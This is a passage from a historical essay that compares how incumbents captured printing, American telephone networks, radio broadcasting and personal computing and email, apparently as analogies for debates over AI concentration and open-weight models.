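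The earlier Hussite movement gives a rough idea of what armed protection could achieve without printing. In the fifteenth century, the followers of Jan Hus, a Czech priest whom the Church had burned for heresy, held out in Bohemia for generations because local nobles and towns fought for them. But their reforms never took hold across Germany as Luther's later did, helped by cheap pamphlets.

### The Index and the Stationers

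Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index of Prohibited Books in 1559, more than a century after Gutenberg's invention and 42 years after Luther's theses. The Index worked only where local authorities would search bookshops and punish printers, as they did in Italy and Spain. Elsewhere it could even help the Church's opponents. Thomas James, the first librarian of the Bodleian in Oxford, used the Church's lists of banned books as a guide to what his library should buy. After the Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633 and forbade new editions of his work, he sent his last major book to a publisher in Leiden, in the Protestant Netherlands, where it appeared in 1638.

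England's rulers relied on the printers themselves to police the press. In 1557 Queen Mary and her husband Philip gave a charter to the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's book trade. With few exceptions, only its members could print, and its officers could search premises and seize illegal books and presses. This arrangement let the Crown enforce its rules without paying for officers, while protecting the leading printers from competitors. Later decrees confined printing almost entirely to London, with one press each for the universities of Oxford and Cambridge, and a 1637 decree limited the number of master printers to 20.

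Political conflict broke this arrangement before any new technology did. Parliament abolished the court that enforced the decrees in 1641, shortly before the civil war. According to Hodder Education Magazines' *The printing press*, English output rose from an average of 6,000 titles in the 1630s to 20,000 in the 1640s. Parliament restored licensing in 1643 so that it could censor the press itself. The system returned in full under an act of 1662, lapsed for six years from 1679, and ended in 1695 when the House of Commons declined to renew it.

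The Commons' reasons were mostly practical. The philosopher John Locke had complained, for example, that the Company's monopoly left English scholars with bad and expensive editions of Latin authors while the Dutch printed better ones. After the act lapsed, printers set up in provincial towns, and London had a daily newspaper by 1702. The government could still prosecute authors and printers for seditious libel, but only after they had published.

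Printers in other countries made similar bargains. The archive Primary Sources on Copyright describes societies of printers, in Venice from 1567 and in Leipzig from 1595, that city councils and the trade used to restrict competition. In Venice, membership became compulsory in 1653 for everyone in the book industry.

### The Ottoman Empire

The Ottoman Empire seems to have restricted printing before it could spread. By the traditional account, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in Arabic script in 1485, when hardly anyone there could have printed in it. Ibrahim Müteferrika, an official and scholar, received permission to print in Ottoman Turkish only in 1727, and the permission excluded religious books. Jewish refugees from Spain had been printing in Hebrew in Istanbul since the 1490s, so presses were available.

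The economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin argue that the Ottomans were slow to adopt printing because it threatened a source of the sultan's legitimacy. Religious scholars legitimised his rule and required little in return, but their standing depended on their control of handwritten and spoken learning. Gunpowder posed no such threat, and the Ottomans adopted it quickly. European rulers depended less on clergy for their legitimacy, and many wanted to be free of the pope.

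The evidence for a ban is too weak to support the argument. No text of the 1485 order survives, and some historians doubt that it existed. Demand may also have been weak, since Müteferrika's press produced only 17 works and others were slow to follow. But if the ban was real, it supports the speed condition in its simplest form, because one authority acted before printers had customers and no neighbouring ruler was producing cheap books for the same readers in their own script.

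### Who gained

A few poor people prospered from printing. Thomas Platter, born in 1499, wandered Europe without money and began his formal schooling at 18. He worked as a rope maker in Zürich to pay for books, taught himself Greek and Hebrew, and became a prosperous schoolmaster, professor and printer. But German History in Documents and Images' *Centers of Catholic and Protestant Printing (16th century)* notes that only a small part of the population could read fully. Many people encountered print through pamphlets read aloud or caricatures of the pope.

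Highly educated people gained more reliably. Before printing, the median Italian professor earned about as much as a skilled worker. Professors' pay then rose sharply, most of all in the sciences, and Dittmar and Seabold describe the result as an increase in inequality.

Gutenberg lost his workshop to a creditor, and many printers who followed him printed too many copies of the same few texts. According to *Print and the Reformation*, the trade retreated to the large commercial cities, where publishers had access to capital, and the surviving printers increasingly depended on church and state for orders.

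The princes who sheltered the reformers gained most clearly. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2017) shows from German records that they closed monasteries and took their wealth. New building shifted from churches towards palaces and administrative offices, especially in Protestant territories, and graduates of Protestant universities increasingly took administrative jobs. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 let rulers choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their subjects. Townspeople also made a lasting gain, because many cities that adopted the Reformation passed laws committing them to public schools and poor relief.

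In 1525 printing helped rebel peasants in southern Germany spread their demands, but it did not give them power over the lords. Their pamphlet, the Twelve Articles, made demands including an end to serfdom and the right to choose their own pastors. Printers produced perhaps 25,000 copies within months, and it was one of the most successful political pamphlets of the age. The lords' armies, which had cavalry and cannon, crushed the revolt that year, killing tens of thousands.

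### Speed or rival rulers

The head start, one of the two readings of "outpace" set out earlier, fits printing badly. England had had presses for 81 years when Mary issued the charter, yet the Crown and the Stationers still took control and mostly kept it until 1695. Italian printers had an even longer start before the Index, and early spread did not prevent the technology's capture in either country.

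The endless race fits better, but the model in the previous section used a single rate of capture. In Europe the rate varied by territory, and books crossed borders. Printers in Wittenberg and Leiden could supply readers in Leipzig, Rome and London even when incumbents had captured printing in those three cities. Dittmar finds that after printing spread, scientific activity grew particularly where printing combined with universities and political competition, which offers some support for this view. Speed still mattered, because rival rulers could protect only a trade that already existed in their towns, but their rivalry better explains why printing stayed partly free for 250 years.

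This kind of protection lasts only while rulers disagree, which is one reason to follow American and Chinese policy on open models. In 1529, for example, Catholic and Lutheran princes agreed on the death penalty across the Empire for Anabaptists, who rejected infant baptism and often refused to swear oaths or bear arms. Few printers would take Anabaptist work after that, and the movement survived mainly in places such as Moravia, where local nobles ignored the order.

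## Independent telephone companies in the United States, 1894 to 1921

Telephone companies depended on each other in a way that printers did not, because a customer of one company could call a customer of another only if both companies agreed to connect their lines. Around 1900, thousands of small American companies and farmers' groups built their own networks, which came to include about half of the country's telephones. The Bell company refused to connect with most of them, and by the mid-1920s it no longer faced competing networks.

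### Networks for places Bell had passed over

Two patents had given the American Bell Telephone Company, later reorganised as AT&T, a legal monopoly. According to Mises Wire, they expired in March 1893 and January 1894. During its monopoly, Bell mainly served businesses in cities. In *Universal Service*, Mueller (1997) counts about 240,000 Bell telephones in 1894, or one for every 225 people. At least 85% of the telephones were in businesses. Rural areas had 63% of the population but 3% of Bell's subscribers.

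These neglected places were also the cheapest to serve. Operators at a telephone exchange connected callers by hand at a switchboard, and a large switchboard cost more per subscriber than a small one. Merchants in Newark, Missouri, a town of 400, wanted to telephone their suppliers 40 miles away in Quincy, Illinois, so they paid for a line by selling shares locally and selling tickets for future calls.

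Farmers often built lines without a company. Between five and twenty houses shared a line, and each household looked after the poles on its own land. Where several lines met, a farmer's wife or daughter usually connected the calls by hand. Her household could therefore block calls, and a telephone employee complained that some men could not reach a neighbouring district because the family in between disliked the people there.

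Telephone companies outside Bell, known as independents, promised to free Americans from Bell's "tyranny", according to the historian Robert MacDougall. In *The People's Telephone*, he argues that the way they built networks was more radical than their speeches. According to the publisher's summary of his later book, which Klein (2014) quotes in *Competition in Early Telephone Networks*, both idealists and opportunists ran these systems.

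By Mueller's figures, the independents had about 3.1 million of the country's 6.2 million telephones at the end of 1907. This supports the common claim, repeated in Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, that Bell's share had fallen to half by that year. But about 830,000 of the independents' telephones already connected to Bell's lines, so rival networks not connected to Bell had about 37% of all telephones.

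### Lower prices and two telephones

Indianapolis had 2,286 telephone subscribers in 1898, when the city allowed a second company to operate if it charged no more than about half of Bell's rates. By 1906 the new company had 9,354 subscribers and Bell had 7,670, so a customer of either company could reach at least three times as many subscribers as before. Across the country, the average monthly charge for local service fell by more than half between 1894 and 1900.

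AT&T found in 1909 that cities with competition had 11.2 telephones per 100 people, compared with 8.2 in cities without it. Its comptroller attributed part of the difference to lower prices. Mueller explains that some of those prices were too low to last because many new companies had set aside no money to replace worn-out equipment. By 1906 independents in several large cities were asking for price increases of 20 to 50%.

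Competition also gave customers the power to leave Bell. After Bell raised its rates in Paducah, Kentucky, nearly all the city's retail merchants ordered their Bell telephones taken out on the same day in 1911, and Bell lost 700 subscribers in two months. Competition helped some people whom Bell did not want as customers. In St Joseph, Missouri, a Bell report classed 102 of the independent company's subscribers as undesirable because they were Black.

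This choice divided the network. In 1904, 60% of American cities with more than 5,000 people had competing exchanges, which usually were not connected to each other. Anyone who needed to reach everybody had to pay for two telephones. In Louisville in 1910, 86% of banks but only 9% of homes had both.

### Why the smaller network needs the connection more

A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as other people join. Among n telephones there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of callers, so 10 telephones allow 45 pairs and 20 allow 190. If 14 of the 20 belong to one company and six to another, and the two networks do not connect, only 91 + 15 = 106 pairs can talk.

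A newcomer who cares equally about reaching all 20 people will prefer the company that serves 14 of them unless the smaller one is much cheaper. Each person who joins the larger company gives the next newcomer more reason to join it. If the companies connect their networks, a newcomer can reach all 20 people through either one and can choose between them on price and service instead.

Connecting the two companies would give each customer of the small one 14 more people to call, but each customer of the large one only six more. J. W. Gleed, who worked for Bell's company in Missouri and Kansas, used similar arithmetic in 1907 to oppose a law that would have forced telephone companies to connect. If his company had 6,000 subscribers and a rival had 1,001, he said, the law would let each of the rival's customers reach 7,000 people instead of 1,000, at no cost to the rival.

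Bell had refused such requests since 1894, and courts mostly allowed it to. Judges treated telephone companies as common carriers, which must serve the public without discrimination, but they relied on railway cases to hold that this duty did not extend to competitors.

At first, however, Bell's refusal to connect with the independents hurt Bell too. Callers mostly wanted to reach people nearby. In a Bell study of New York and Pennsylvania in 1900, about 98% of calls from places with exchanges went less than 50 miles. In Middletown, New York, the independent exchange had 400 subscribers and Bell had 89, so most residents had little reason to choose Bell for its lines to distant cities.

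When an independent telephone company in Norwalk, Ohio, brought a case to force Bell to connect to its network, the state's other independents persuaded the company to drop the case in 1896. They saw that a victory might give Bell access to dozens of towns that only the independents could reach.

### How AT&T took the networks apart

AT&T's first effective response was to build toll lines, which link one exchange to another. From about 1898, its local companies extended these lines to nearby towns they had previously ignored. Between 1902 and 1907, the independents' share of toll calls fell from 37% to 24%. The most important lines were under 100 miles long and used technology available to everyone, so Mueller doubts the common view that AT&T won through superior long-distance equipment.

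In 1901 Bell began offering connections to independents that did not compete with it directly, provided that they used its telephones and no other company's toll lines. Theodore Vail, who returned to run AT&T in 1907, dropped the rule about telephones and later allowed some companies to keep using other toll lines. The share of non-competing independents' telephones connected to Bell rose from a quarter at the start of 1907 to 81% three years later.

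A small-town company had good reason to accept a connection to Bell, since its customers could then call Chicago or New York. But each agreement added a town to Bell's network and so removed a reason to join the rival one. The United States Telephone Company, which ran independent long-distance lines in Ohio, tried to prevent this with contracts that bound local exchanges to it for 99 years. In 1909 a court struck down the contracts as a monopoly. The same year, Bell cut its toll rates in parts of Ohio, and its traffic there rose by 53% while its revenue fell by only 12%. The owners of the United States Telephone Company sold out, and the company ended up with the bank J.P. Morgan & Co.

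The bank also helped with the next step, buying independent companies. In the autumn of 1910 Vail and a Morgan partner, H. P. Davison, met about 25 independent leaders at a Chicago hotel. Vail proposed that AT&T take most of the large cities and long-distance lines and leave smaller places to the independents. He promised that the merged companies would have enough capital to cover the owners' past losses. Many owners were ready to sell, because investors had been cautious since the financial panic of 1907 and the independents were failing to build a network as wide as Bell's. In 1912 alone, Bell bought about 136,000 telephones and sold 43,000.

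The independents had gone from almost nothing to half of the country's telephones in 14 years. In the simple head-start model described earlier, 50% was the point after which incumbents could no longer recapture a technology. Reaching it did not protect the independents, because thousands of separate owners held their half and Bell could make each of them a different offer.

### One system, and one owner

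Vail put his case to the public in AT&T's 1907 annual report under the slogan "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". He used "universal service" to mean that every subscriber should be able to call every other, and he made no firm promise to put a telephone in every home. He was willing to let the government regulate prices in return for a monopoly.

Requiring rival networks to connect was an alternative that would have kept competition. Vail opposed it because he saw it as a way for small companies to live off his. AT&T's letters show that refusing to connect also gave it leverage. In 1912 the head of its company in Kentucky expected both networks to continue "until the people there get tired of two systems" and accept a merger with higher rates.

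By 1913 AT&T faced a federal antitrust case and proposals for the government to take over its long-distance lines. That December its vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the Attorney General with three promises, now known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T would give up control of the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies, and let independent exchanges use its long-distance lines.

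The promise to connect was of almost no use to the independents. It covered only exchanges more than 50 miles apart, which excluded most calls. An independent had to build a line to the nearest Bell exchange, pay ten cents a call on top of the normal charge and let Bell carry the call the rest of the way. Bell's customers could not call the independent's customers in return. Mueller finds no evidence that any sizeable independent accepted these terms.

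The ban on purchases had more effect, but officials soon allowed mergers in which the companies exchanged territories. Around Buffalo, for instance, Bell took the city and the independents took Rochester and Jamestown, which left each city with a single supplier. According to an AT&T statement reproduced by History of Computer Communications, the company bought about 423,000 telephones between 1914 and 1920 and sold 233,000. Some of the telephones it bought may have come from companies that did not compete with it.

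Congress removed the remaining obstacle with the Willis-Graham Act of 1921, which let competing telephone companies merge if the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, approved. Graham, one of the two sponsors the act was named after, argued that people were better off with one system "even though it may be at an advanced rate". From 1921 to 1934, AT&T bought about 1.1 million telephones and sold 151,000.

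### Predation or preference

Economic historians disagree about why Bell won. Weiman and Levin (1994), in *Preying for Monopoly?*, argue that Bell's southern company deliberately destroyed competition. It priced below cost wherever a rival appeared, which left even surviving rivals without the cash to expand. It also built toll lines before there was demand for them, to isolate small-town companies and force them to merge on its terms.

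*Competition in a Network Industry* (1994) likewise calls AT&T's response predatory, but adds that it worked because regulation and imperfect capital markets kept challengers from entering every market at once. For example, a company usually needed a city's permission to string wires, and Bell's lobbying helped block a competitor in Denver. New York never had a competing exchange, which weakened independents up to about 80 miles away.

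MacDougall also writes, in Active History's *The People’s Telephone and the Internet Today*, that people overrate consumer choice and overlook how much politics and regulation shape communications.

Mueller accepts that Bell sold below cost in some cities and covered the losses with profits from its monopolies elsewhere. But he thinks price wars rarely drove rivals out, and that users eventually wanted a single network. His best example is Buffalo, where the independent advertised its lower rates and installed automatic switching, yet lost customers to Bell, which had nearly three times as many subscribers. In Jamestown, where the same independent group had the larger exchange, Bell lost ground. Network effects explain both results more easily than predation by Bell does.

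The two accounts partly concern different regions. Weiman and Levin studied the South, where many independents were short of money and collapsed early. Mueller's strongest cases come from cities where independents were still in business when officials let them merge.

Even so, wanting one connected network is different from wanting one owner. In Los Angeles, where the two companies were about equal in size, voters in a 1915 referendum backed compulsory connection between them by 63,194 to 14,921. The city's engineer had already reported that running the connection would cost about a third of the companies' combined revenue, and in 1917 they merged under Bell instead. His estimate is the best argument for the merger. But users had grown tired of a divided network partly because Bell, and for years most of the independents, had refused to connect the two systems.

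Businesses felt the division most. A student who questioned 150 people in Los Angeles in 1916 found that it troubled all 50 businessmen but only 33 of the 50 housewives.

### What subscribers kept

People kept the telephones. In 1917 about 19,550 American places had an exchange, and the number of exchanges barely grew over the next 15 years. By 1920, 39% of farms had a telephone, compared with 30% of all households. The share of farms was 86% in Iowa and 6% in South Carolina. Mueller credits competition between the networks for the spread of telephones, but his own statistics suggest that wealth mattered more. Differences in the value of farms account for 29% of the variation in farm telephones between states, and the independents' market share accounts for 13%.

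Many communities also kept a local company. In 1918 independents still ran more exchanges than Bell, though by then most of their telephones depended on Bell for calls to the rest of the country.

Customers lost the low prices that competition had forced on both sides. Under the rates proposed for the merged system in Buffalo, a home sharing its line with three others would still pay $24 a year, but the line would be limited to 600 calls, and each extra call would cost four cents.

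They also lost the right to start again. In 1912 a company asked Ohio's utilities commission for permission to build a cheaper telephone system in the village of New Washington. The village government supported the application, but the commission refused it because the village already had a telephone company.

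## Radio broadcasting in the United States, 1906 to 1934

Federal officials turned away radio stations because two stations on the same frequency can make each other impossible to hear. That was a better reason than Ohio's utilities commission had for turning away a second telephone company, which was that one was enough. In 1925, colleges, churches, unions and other non-profit groups ran about two-fifths of American radio stations. By 1934 they had 2% of the country's broadcasting time, according to the media historian Robert McChesney in *An Almost Incredible Absurdity for a Democracy* (1991).

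### Colleges, churches and a hotel

The inventor Reginald Fessenden demonstrated speech by radio in Massachusetts in December 1906. For years afterwards people mostly used radio to send Morse code from one point to another, and thousands of amateurs built sets and joined in. The Navy wanted the federal government to control every station, but Congress did not go that far. According to the libertarian site Mises Daily, the Radio Act of 1912 kept about half of the usable frequencies for the government and let private stations use the rest if they had a licence from the Secretary of Commerce.

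Broadcasting, in which a station transmits to anyone who wants to listen, grew rapidly after 1920. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Educational Radio to 1967* counts 218 stations in May 1922 and 571 in 1925, 128 of them owned by educational institutions. A National Radio Club list from the 1920s includes a Seattle church, a Miami Beach hotel and a school of chiropractic.

Many of these stations were run casually. In 1922, a newspaper publisher gave a transmitter to the Alabama Polytechnic Institute, in the small town of Auburn, and the staff broadcast for one hour a week. According to S. E. Frost's *Education's Own Stations* (1937), they read their fan mail together before going on air, and nobody minded if the programme started ten minutes late. Companies also ran stations, mainly to advertise their other business. As late as 1929, few if any made a profit from broadcasting itself.

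### Why two stations could not share a frequency

A radio station sends out a wave that oscillates at a fixed rate, called its frequency, and varies the strength of the wave to carry speech or music. A receiver selects a station by responding to its frequency and ignoring others. If two stations use almost the same frequency, the receiver responds to both, and their waves add together:

cos(2πf₁t) + cos(2πf₂t) = 2 cos(π(f₁ − f₂)t) × cos(π(f₁ + f₂)t)

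The last factor is a wave midway between the two frequencies, f₁ and f₂, which the receiver picks up as one station. The factor before it makes that wave grow and fade f₁ − f₂ times a second, and the receiver turns changes in strength into sound. Two stations 1,000 cycles a second apart therefore produce a steady whistle over both programmes, an effect engineers call heterodyning.

When two stations share a frequency, the whistle reaches further than their programmes, because a wave too weak to carry intelligible speech can still interfere with a stronger one. After dark, the upper atmosphere also reflects these waves back to the ground hundreds of miles away. In 1927, federal regulators put Nebraska Wesleyan University's station on the same frequency as one in Tulsa, Oklahoma, more than 300 miles away, and listeners put up with the whistling, called heterodyning, for two months.

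Officials therefore kept channels 10 kilocycles (10,000 cycles a second) apart. The broadcast band ran from 550 to 1,500 kilocycles and had 96 channels, of which the United States could use 90. Distant stations could use the same channel at low power, and nearby stations could take turns. But a city could not keep adding stations the way Strasbourg or Venice had added printers.

### The breakdown of 1926

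Congress wrote the 1912 Act for point-to-point messages. Herbert Hoover, who became Secretary of Commerce in 1921, used it to assign frequencies to broadcasters anyway. Federal courts ruled against his department in 1923 and again in 1926, when a judge held that it could not assign wavelengths or hours at all (Moss and Fein, 2003, *Radio Regulation Revisited*). Hoover did not appeal, and the department stopped trying to enforce its assignments.

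About 200 new stations soon started, and the total power of American stations rose by 75%. Existing stations moved to whatever frequency they liked. In Los Angeles, eleven stations paired off for an "Interference Hour" to show people how bad interference could get, according to Mishkind's *The Great Frequency Move of 1928*.

The *Chicago Tribune* had sued a station that had moved too close to its own frequency, and that November an Illinois judge ordered the newcomer to stay at least 50 kilocycles away because the *Tribune*'s station had been there longer. This remedy would have given the first station to use a frequency a right to it, much as a homesteader acquired land.

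Congress instead ruled out private ownership of frequencies in the Radio Act of February 1927, which created the Federal Radio Commission to license stations that served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Congress gave the Commission almost no guidance on what that phrase meant.

### General Order 40

The Commission issued General Order 40, its main reorganisation, in August 1928 and put it into effect that November. The order set aside 40 channels, eight for each of five zones, for powerful stations that would each have a channel to themselves at night. About 600 other stations had to share the remaining 50 channels, at lower power and often at different times of day.

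Licences lasted three months, and anyone could apply for a station's place when its licence ran out. The Commission usually split the hours between the rivals, giving most to the one it considered worthier. Stations with few hours struggled to stay on the air. By the autumn of 1929 the country had over 100 fewer stations, although the Commission had refused few renewals outright.

In its 1929 report, the Commission argued that commercial stations provided a general public service because they had to broadcast what listeners wanted. It called stations run by educational and religious groups "propaganda" stations. It said that it meant no insult by the term, but that there were too few channels for every group with a viewpoint to have its own.

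Listeners gained something from the reorganisation. Radio Broadcast magazine predicted in 1928 that it would bring clear reception on most of the dial. The networks, which sent the same programme to many stations over telephone lines, gained most. NBC made its first broadcast in November 1926, and CBS followed in 1927. That year they had 44 affiliated stations, or 6.4% of the total. By 1931 they had 30% of stations and nearly 70% of American broadcasting, measured by power and hours on the air. All but three of the 40 clear channels went to stations the networks owned or supplied.

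In September 1928 the Commission adopted General Order 43, which would have restrained the networks by limiting clear-channel stations within 300 miles of each other to one hour of identical programmes each evening. But the Commission postponed the rule five times and repealed it in December 1929, before it took effect (Radio Service Bulletin, *General Orders of the Federal Radio Commission*, 1928).

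### How the college stations disappeared

Frost confirms the figures that historians usually give. The government issued 202 broadcast licences to educational institutions from 1921 to 1936, and the institutions still held 38 of them on 1 January 1937. His yearly counts show when they lost the rest:

| Period | Licences issued | Licences lost | Held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–1924 | 151 | 49 | 102 |
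| 1925 | 25 | 37 | 90 |
| 1926–1927 | 16 | 16 | 90 |
| 1928–1930 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| 1931–1936 | 5 | 17 | 38 |

Frost worked for an educational council that NBC had helped to start, but he checked each licence with the institution and against government files.

Institutions lost 94 of the 164 licences before the end of 1926, when the Commission did not yet exist, so the Commission can have caused at most 70 of the losses, or 43%. More than half of the 164 licences lasted less than two years. The total slightly overstates the decline, because some institutions, such as Auburn, gave up one licence and later obtained another.

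The timing suggests that the new system caused some of the losses. Institutions lost about 9% of their licences in 1926 and again in 1927, then 26% in 1928, 18% in 1929 and 15% in 1930. The Depression came too late to explain the jump in 1928. If the losses had continued at 9% a year, institutions would have lost about 22 licences from 1928 to 1930 instead of 45. This suggests that the new system caused perhaps 20 of the losses, though the comparison is crude. Losses may have been unusually low in 1926 and 1927 because so many weak stations had closed in 1925.

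The Commission told the Senate that it had licensed 95 educational institutions between February 1927 and the start of 1932, of which 44 were still broadcasting. Another 23 had transferred their licences to commercial operators, 18 had given up, and the Commission had deleted 10 for cause. The newsletter Education by Radio, which reprinted these figures, objected that many of the "voluntary" departures were not voluntary.

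Its best example was Nebraska Wesleyan University, whose station, WCAJ, had one-seventh of the hours on a frequency it shared from 1927 with WOW, an NBC affiliate in Omaha. In February 1930 WOW asked for all the hours. The university had to send people to Washington for a three-day hearing, and the Commission's examiner recommended granting the request. The Commission overruled him in May 1931. WOW appealed, and the university won again in court in February 1932.

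In May 1933 WOW applied again. The university had won every ruling, but it could not face another expensive case, so it sold WOW its rights for less than the value of its equipment. WCAJ stopped broadcasting on 1 August. This account comes from Tyler (1933), *Educational Broadcasting Station Succumbs to Commercial Attack*. Tyler worked for the educators' lobby, but the cost of repeated cases was a problem whether or not one agrees with the lobby.

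Other stations closed because of both regulation and lack of money, in varying proportions. Antioch College in Ohio had a small audience and no money for performers or the new equipment that the Commission required. The University of Arkansas received such poor hours that it leased nearly all its airtime to advertisers. Its programme director complained that the Commission never cut a station off the air but "cuts off our head, our arms and our legs" and lets it die naturally, according to Current's *Tuning out education, Chapter 3*.

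In Auburn, money was the main problem. The institute had moved its station to Birmingham and shared ownership with two other state colleges, but the city withdrew its subsidy during the Depression, when many Alabama schools owed their staff more than a year's pay. In 1932 the colleges leased the station to a company that promised them seven free hours a week, which they could hardly use because they could not afford the telephone lines that carried programmes to the studio. The institute's P. O. Davis concluded that colleges should supply programmes and leave others to run stations.

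### The campaign for a quarter of the channels

The networks made the same suggestion, offering educators free airtime. NBC and the Carnegie Corporation backed Frost's employer, a council that promoted such cooperation. Many university presidents with shrinking budgets found the offer attractive. But a college that relied on a network's airtime could not choose its own hours or stop the network from dropping it.

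Educators who wanted their own stations formed a rival body, the National Committee on Education by Radio, in December 1930. It drafted a bill to reserve 15% of channels for education and government. Senator Simeon Fess introduced the bill, but Congress never passed it. Much of the labour movement joined the campaign because the unions' only station, WCFL in Chicago, was constantly defending its place on the air. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Paulist Fathers, a Catholic order with a station in New York, also joined.

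In 1934, Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield proposed reserving 25% of channels for non-profit stations. A petition in the Congressional Record (1934) lists the intended beneficiaries as educational, religious, agricultural, labour, cooperative and similar associations. The broadcasters' chief lobbyist said such measures would have destroyed "the whole structure of broadcasting in America". The Senate rejected the amendment by 42 votes to 23 that May.

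The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Act of 1934* says that the law Congress passed the next month caused little controversy. But more than a third of the senators who voted had supported a drastic change to it. Congress did tell the new Federal Communications Commission, which replaced the Radio Commission, to study reserved channels. In January 1935 the new commission advised against them and proposed a conference on cooperation instead.

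### Regulation, property and good intentions

McChesney argues that commercial broadcasters owed their victory to regulation. Three commissioners with close ties to the industry drew up the 1928 plan in unpublicised meetings with commercial broadcasters and engineers, and neither Congress nor the public had much say. He also points out that Britain and Canada openly studied how to organise broadcasting and chose non-profit systems.

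The economist Thomas Hazlett agrees that regulation favoured large stations but draws nearly the opposite lesson. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) describes a workable system of first-come rights before 1927, which the Commerce Department enforced and the courts were beginning to recognise. He thinks politicians and leading broadcasters replaced it because broadcasters received free licences and protection from new rivals, while officials gained influence over what stations transmitted. In his view, Hoover let the airwaves fall into chaos in 1926 to force Congress to act. A Hoover Institution review of Hazlett's later book quotes a suggestive line from Hoover's memoirs, that "the very success of the voluntary system" had made it hard to get legislation.

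Moss and Fein doubt that selfish motives explain the law. They find that members of Congress feared a few owners would buy up the frequencies and control public opinion. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas argued that people could start new newspapers if a trust bought all the existing ones, but nobody could start a new station once the band was full. So the 1927 Act contained rules against monopoly. If Congress meant to prevent such control, it failed quickly, because two networks dominated broadcasting within four years.

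Property rights would have helped some small stations. Nebraska Wesleyan could have kept its frequency without defending it every time WOW applied, or sold it for a proper price. But property rights would not have paid salaries in Alabama, and a union that arrived after the band was full would have had to buy a frequency. Rural listeners might also have been worse off. Jackson (2023), in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, concludes that private ownership would have brought more stations to cities but much less service to rural areas.

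McChesney is more convincing about 1928 than about the whole decline, because most of the college licences had gone before the Commission made any decisions. But the Commission could have kept the channels clear without imposing three-month licences or presuming that commercial stations served the public better. It could still have given colleges longer licences and usable evening hours.

### Why the amateurs survived

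The Federal Radio Commission treated amateurs much more generously. According to its *Annual Report*, amateurs held 16,829 licences in June 1929, and the Commission saw "no need for choosing among applicants". Amateurs used frequencies outside the broadcast band and could not make money from them, so they did not compete with the networks. They could talk to one another but not broadcast to the public.

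The comparison suggests that when a real hazard justifies licensing, the survival of small operators depends on whether officials must choose between applicants. If anyone who meets a fixed standard can have a licence, as the amateurs could, small operators need only be able to meet it. If officials must choose, small operators also depend on how officials compare applicants and how often operators must defend their place. A hearing in Washington took a much larger share of a college's budget than of a network's. Reserved channels would have spared colleges that contest, though not the cost of running a station. Officials had to choose between broadcasters because the band was too full to add stations without interference, whereas the dangers behind proposals to test or restrict open-weight models do not limit how many models can exist.

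Regulators reserved channels for non-profit stations in 1941, when they opened a new band for FM radio. A new invention had reopened the field, as in Wu's cycle. In 1948 the government began to license non-commercial stations with no tie to a school, church, union or civic group. The first of these licences went to Lewis Kimball Hill, a pacifist and former radio reporter, according to Macmillan's *Nonprofit Radio and NPR*.

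## Personal computers, email and the web

A personal computer needed no federal licence, because one person's machine could not interfere with another's. In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, July 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak recalls the Californian "hardware hackers" who used this freedom in the 1970s. Many people on the left hated computers, which they associated with IBM and the military. The hackers shared some of those politics but loved computers, and they thought small, cheap ones could liberate people. Barak credits their movement with leading to the Apple II and the personal computer.

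Barak, who works on AI safety, worries that AI is moving the other way. AI systems are becoming larger and more expensive under the scaling laws that Amodei also cited, and the few organisations that can afford these systems might keep all the value they generate. He fears that concentrated power could be the "default path", though not an inevitable one. He also doubts that centralising AI first can lead to a decentralised future, since violent revolutions have often led to authoritarian rule.

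### From a kit to Windows

When IBM announced its System/360 mainframes in 1964, rents started at $2,700 a month. In January 1975 a small company in New Mexico offered a computer kit, the Altair 8800, for about $400. Hobbyists near Stanford founded the Homebrew Computer Club that spring to share designs. One member, Steve Wozniak, designed the Apple II, which went on sale in 1977. Two years later the spreadsheet program VisiCalc gave accountants a reason to buy one without asking their company's computer department.

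IBM responded in 1981 with a personal computer, or PC. To finish it quickly, IBM bought the processor from Intel and the operating system, the program that runs all the others, from Microsoft. Microsoft kept the right to sell the system to other manufacturers. Compaq then wrote its own version of IBM's start-up code and began selling compatible machines in 1983, and many other companies followed. In 1987 IBM tried to regain control with a new design that competitors would have to license, but most kept building the old one.

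Nearly all these machines ran Microsoft's operating system, and most had Intel processors. In 1999 the trial judge in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft found that Windows had at least 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs. He described a network effect in which programmers wrote for the system with the most users, and users chose that system because it had the most programs. A similar effect had favoured the larger telephone company in a city.

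This history is awkward for the speed condition, because the personal computer spread too fast for IBM, the incumbent, to keep control of it, yet that did not protect users from newcomers. Microsoft, which did not yet exist when the Altair appeared, and Intel, then a much smaller company than IBM, ended up owning the parts everyone needed.

Still, Microsoft had less control over PC owners than Bell had over telephone subscribers. People owned their machines and could install any program without asking Microsoft or the manufacturer. Netscape, for example, could distribute its web browser in 1994 without Microsoft's agreement. But owners continued to depend on Microsoft to fix Windows. When Microsoft ended standard support for Windows 10 in October 2025, PCs running it kept working, but those without extended support stopped receiving security fixes.

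### Email on two companies' servers

Email and the web run on open protocols, which are published rules that anyone can build into a program. To deliver a message, the sender's server looks up the MX record of the recipient's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign), a public record that names the server that receives the domain's mail. It then sends the message to that server using a protocol called SMTP. A university, company or household can therefore run a server and reach everyone else's, which is the kind of connection Bell refused to the independents.

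The share of popular mail-receiving domains that run their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026, according to Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*. Google now receives mail for 21.8% of these domains and Microsoft for 16.8%. The next company, Proofpoint, has 1.9%. Berezin, who runs the measurements for a marketing company, classifies the MX records of about 659,000 domains each day. The trend is approximate because his source of popular domains changed in 2022, and some domains that appear to run their own servers actually use a filtering company under their own name.

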